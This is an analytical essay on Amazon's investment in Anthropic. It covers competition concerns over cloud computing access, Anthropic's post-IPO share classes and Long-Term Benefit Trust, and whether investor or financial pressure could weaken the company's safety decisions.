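Amazon owns part of Anthropic and rents computers to Anthropic's competitors. If a competitor fails for lack of computing, Amazon loses a customer, but its stake in Anthropic may become more valuable. The FTC staff thought this might tempt a cloud provider to limit other developers' access to computing. They also described a less direct effect. If a developer is tied to one cloud, other providers lose a big customer and may expand more slowly, which would leave less computing for everyone.

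Computing was scarce at the time. In 2023 some developers reported waiting months for AI chips on the major clouds. One provider admitted internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing but could not commit to long contracts. One provider also wrote that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its chips. Amazon told investors in October 2024 that almost everyone had less capacity than demand, mainly because chips were in short supply.

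This shows that large customers can crowd out small ones, but not that the investments are to blame, since a cloud provider short of chips might prefer a customer with a ten-year contract even if it owned no part of that customer. The staff found that some partners' discounts were much larger than certain advertised ones, but could not compare them with the discounts that other big customers negotiate privately. That comparison would have helped show how much of the partners' discounts came from their ties to an investor and how much from their size.

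Amazon's investment in OpenAI in 2026 makes Amazon less likely to simply favour Anthropic. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers may instead put their own needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". A small developer would still gain nothing, because Amazon now has a financial interest in two of the largest companies that developer would have to compete with for chips.

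Trainium may help such developers in the long run. If Anthropic's work makes it a good alternative to Nvidia's chips, they will have another option, although they will have to rent it from Amazon.

The concern about engineers is the weakest in Amazon's case. The FTC staff asked whether partnerships might concentrate scarce AI talent in a few companies, but their main examples were hiring deals like Microsoft's with Inflection. Amazon's agreement with Anthropic was not a hiring deal, though Amazon did make one with the AI developer Adept in June 2024.

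### Anthropic as a competitor

The best evidence for Amazon's side is Anthropic's growth. Its valuation was $61.5 billion in March 2025, according to Fortune (2026). AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) reports that the company began trading in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion, after the biggest initial public offering on record. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, about 47 percent more than in the second. Claude competes with Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova for business customers.

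Anthropic has become a serious competitor, so if Amazon invested to prevent that, as some critics feared in 2024, it failed badly. How much the investment contributed to Anthropic's success is less clear. Anthropic might have found the money and computing power elsewhere, though probably not easily in 2023, when chips were scarce and it had much less revenue. It also had two of the largest cloud providers behind it, so its success doesn't show that a developer without such backers could do the same.

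Khan has not changed her mind. She told Axios in November 2026 that the cloud providers' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had worried about (quoted by Lichtenberg). Anthropic also acknowledges in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are its investors, customers, distributors and competitors all at once, and calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

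A conflict of interest gives Amazon a reason to harm competition, but a regulator would have to show that Amazon acted on it. Evidence might include Amazon delaying Anthropic's computing capacity to help Nova, giving Anthropic's confidential information to the Nova team, or refusing chips to a smaller developer that was ready to pay for them. The FTC staff reported no such conduct, but they did not set out to investigate it. Their documents end in September 2024, before most of Amazon's investment and almost all of Anthropic's spending commitment.

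## Can a cloud investor change how a safety-focused company behaves?

A safety-focused AI developer will sometimes have to delay a model, sell it to only a few customers or prohibit certain uses. These choices reduce revenue, leaving less money for computing power. Amazon supplies much of Anthropic's computing power and sells Claude to many of its customers. The worry is that Anthropic will compromise on safety once the lost revenue grows large enough, even if Amazon never votes or asks for anything.

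Anthropic has long argued that safety research needs investment on this scale. Researchers can study the dangers of the most capable models only if they have such models, and building them is extremely expensive. A developer that turned the money down would be independent, but it would study weaker models while less cautious companies built the strongest ones. This is a good reason to accept Amazon's money, but the money could still influence how Anthropic behaves, and Anthropic relies on its corporate structure to prevent that.

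### Who controls Anthropic

Since its listing in November 2026, Anthropic has had five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Financial claim | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | Yes | 49.9 percent of the general vote, shared among all holders |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | Yes | None, except where the law requires one |
| F | The seven co-founders' company (one share) | No | 50.1 percent of the general vote |
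| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The Class F share lets the founders elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose. It is meant to help insulate Anthropic's leaders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Issuing new stock does not reduce the share's 50.1 percent of the vote. But Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the share follows the split among Class A holders. It also disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company, according to the same article.

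Investors had more say before the listing. Holders of voting preferred stock then elected one of the seven directors, according to the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Amazon's preferred stock carried no vote, so Amazon had no part in that choice either.

The trust has five seats, and its trustees appoint their own successors. Anthropic says the trustees are independent of its management and investors and hold no equity in the company. The four current trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

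*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes from the filing that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence safety mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the prospectus does not make clear who would have the final say on releasing a powerful but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar interviewed for the article, had seen no explicit rule that the board must decide. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has written authority to halt a release. Anthropic's structure therefore makes it fairly certain that Amazon cannot order a release, though it is much less clear who could stop one.

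### Who can overrule the trust

Critics have long suspected that the trust is weaker than it looks. Its drafters acknowledged in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could amend the trust without the trustees' consent. They intended this as a safeguard for stockholders and set the required majority to increase over time.

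In his 2024 post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website tracking AI companies' safety practices, wrote that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. He added that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. He later considered one of the voting thresholds reasonable, but he still wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement.

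In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter saw the stockholders' power as an advantage. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had independent directors who could overrule its owner, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 they refused to renew its Israeli partner's licence. Unilever lost billions in market value, overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

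In *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), Fried says Anthropic's arrangement is more workable because investors can remove the trust. He expects trustees to push the company in a certain direction but back off before investors throw them out. If he is right, the trustees would get their way on small matters but give in when it mattered most, such as when they needed to stop a dangerous but very profitable model.

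The listing changed who holds this power. On October 22, 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, still described the trust's rules as undisclosed. Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its S-1 four days later. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust with the employees' support. Public shareholders together hold only 49.9 percent of the general vote, so they cannot win such a vote without the founders.

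Amazon is not part of that combination. It can vote its shares only where the law requires a vote, typically on a charter change that would harm the rights of Class N shares. Amazon appears to be the largest holder of Class N and would have a big say in such a vote, but that would help it protect its investment rather than set safety policy.

Stein-Perlman's criticism therefore still applies, but now more to the founders and staff, who also have money at stake, than to investors. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, although all seven have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. Employees have an extra reason to stay loyal to the company, since Rijo found in the contracts that anyone who joins a competitor loses their Class E votes.

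### Pressure without votes

The best evidence that a cloud investor can influence a company without a board vote comes from OpenAI. In November 2023, its nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and cloud provider, had no seat on the board, but it offered jobs to OpenAI's staff. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

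Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review found OpenAI's board fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, so his return is not a clean example of an investor reversing a safety decision. Microsoft's offer was also powerful because the staff had already turned against the board. Amazon would need a similar split at Anthropic to have the same effect, and Anthropic's founders have much more formal power than Altman did.

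If Anthropic weakened a safeguard under pressure, Amazon might have asked for the change, using its right to consult Anthropic's management. Or Anthropic might have acted without being asked, either because it feared for its supply of chips or because it wanted to keep customers from moving to OpenAI, as any company with public shareholders would.

These cases call for different remedies, even though Amazon is easy to blame in all of them. A regulator that blocked the investment would have left most of the pressure on Anthropic in place. If Amazon sold all its shares, Anthropic would probably give its advice less weight, but their cloud contract would still run until 2036 and OpenAI would still be competing for the same customers.

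### When the two companies' interests diverged

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, gave Amazon a strong reason to want Anthropic to compromise. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that military contractors, which include Amazon, could no longer do business with it.

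Anthropic sued instead of giving in. Amazon said in March that AWS customers could keep using Claude for work unconnected with the department, and that it would help customers with military work move to other models. Reuters reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had discussed the dispute with Andy Jassy, who runs Amazon, but what Jassy said is not public. On April 20, Amazon agreed to provide up to $25 billion more.

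Amazon protected its own military business but did not abandon Anthropic or make it back down. This counts against the idea that Anthropic gives way whenever its commitments become expensive for an investor. It is only one case, though, and it concerned how a customer could use Claude. A long delay to a model that AWS wanted to sell to thousands of businesses would be a harder test.

Anthropic did hold Claude Mythos Preview back from general sale that April because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to a limited group of organisations that could use the model to fix them. Amazon's new investment came two weeks later. But AWS was in the group with access, so Amazon got the model when most of its competitors' customers did not.

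In September 2026, Anthropic called for the industry to slow the development of the most advanced models. Amazon appears not to have taken a public position, though it might be expected to dislike the proposal because it is building data centres on the assumption that demand for AI will keep growing. Anthropic has not offered to slow down alone. According to Mowshowitz, it plans to place evaluators inside the company whether or not others do the same, but wants the rest of its proposal to apply across the industry.

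Deference to Amazon could explain that condition, but competition explains it at least as well. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own AI development. A developer with no cloud investor would have the same reason not to slow down alone. He thinks that in the filing, which was written for prospective shareholders, Anthropic played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, likewise expected the listing to put more pressure on Anthropic's governance.

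There is no documented case of Amazon changing a safety decision at Anthropic. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) points out that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares do not, but that having these rights is not evidence that anyone has used them as pressure.

### Whether the funding rewards growth

Amazon's remaining financing depends on Amazon delivering computing capacity, not on Anthropic's sales, so it could help Anthropic through a delay in releasing a model. The revenue targets attached to Google's financing are more worrying. If Anthropic held back a model and missed a target, it could lose financing as well as sales. Google bought $10 billion of stock at the listing, which reduced the remaining funding tied to these targets to $10 billion.

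Amazon's financing still encourages growth indirectly, because Anthropic needs customers to pay for the computing power that comes with it.

Anthropic can afford to delay a model release briefly. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the accompanying private share sale. If holding back a model cost it a quarter of its revenue for three months, it would lose about $4.3 billion at the third-quarter rate, less than 4 percent of those proceeds.

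A long pause would be much harder. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 2026, nearly all of them presumably for computing and infrastructure. If revenue stopped growing, it would total about $68 billion over a year, which would not cover those commitments, let alone salaries, so Anthropic would have to draw on its cash. These commitments are the strongest form of dependence in Anthropic's finances, but its contract with Amazon requires an average of only $11 billion a year. Anthropic has promised most of the money to other suppliers, and it would have to pay them even if Amazon wanted it to slow down.

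### Amazon's dependence on Anthropic

Amazon has a lot to lose from a serious fight. Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, their second day of trading, up from the offering price of $83. Counting its unconverted notes, Amazon gained about $20.6 billion on paper, more than the $18 billion it had invested in total, and an equal fall in the share price would erase that gain.

Amazon's chip business also depends on Anthropic, which helps develop Trainium and is the chip's showcase customer. If Amazon cut Anthropic off, it would have to find other customers for many Trainium chips, and those customers might first have to rewrite their software. Amazon would probably also materially breach the cloud contract, which could free Anthropic from the commitment that gives Amazon leverage.

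A threat by Amazon to stop supplying Anthropic is not very believable. Amazon could more believably threaten to offer worse terms on capacity that Anthropic has not yet ordered, give another customer priority for a new chip, or put less effort into selling Claude.

Amazon's dependence on Anthropic does not make it a reliable supporter of safety. Amazon could lose far more from an accident that destroyed customers' trust in Claude than from a delay, so it has good reason to favour caution about harms customers would notice. It has less reason to care about dangers that are remote or would fall mainly on people who are neither customers nor shareholders. Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust partly to take such dangers seriously.

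### Why private pressure would be hard to see

If Amazon did press Anthropic on safety, the public might never find out. Jassy could raise a concern by phone. Some details of Amazon's rights are already redacted in the British decision. Employees who knew of a request might be bound by confidentiality or own stock that would lose value if they spoke.

Amazon's influence would leave even less evidence if Anthropic anticipated what Amazon wanted. An Anthropic manager might decide not to propose delaying a model by three months because AWS had already planned a launch around it. Amazon would not have asked for anything, and Anthropic would have no rejected proposal in its files. Even investigators with access to both companies' emails could miss this influence, unless they compared how Anthropic treated similar risks when Amazon had more or less at stake.
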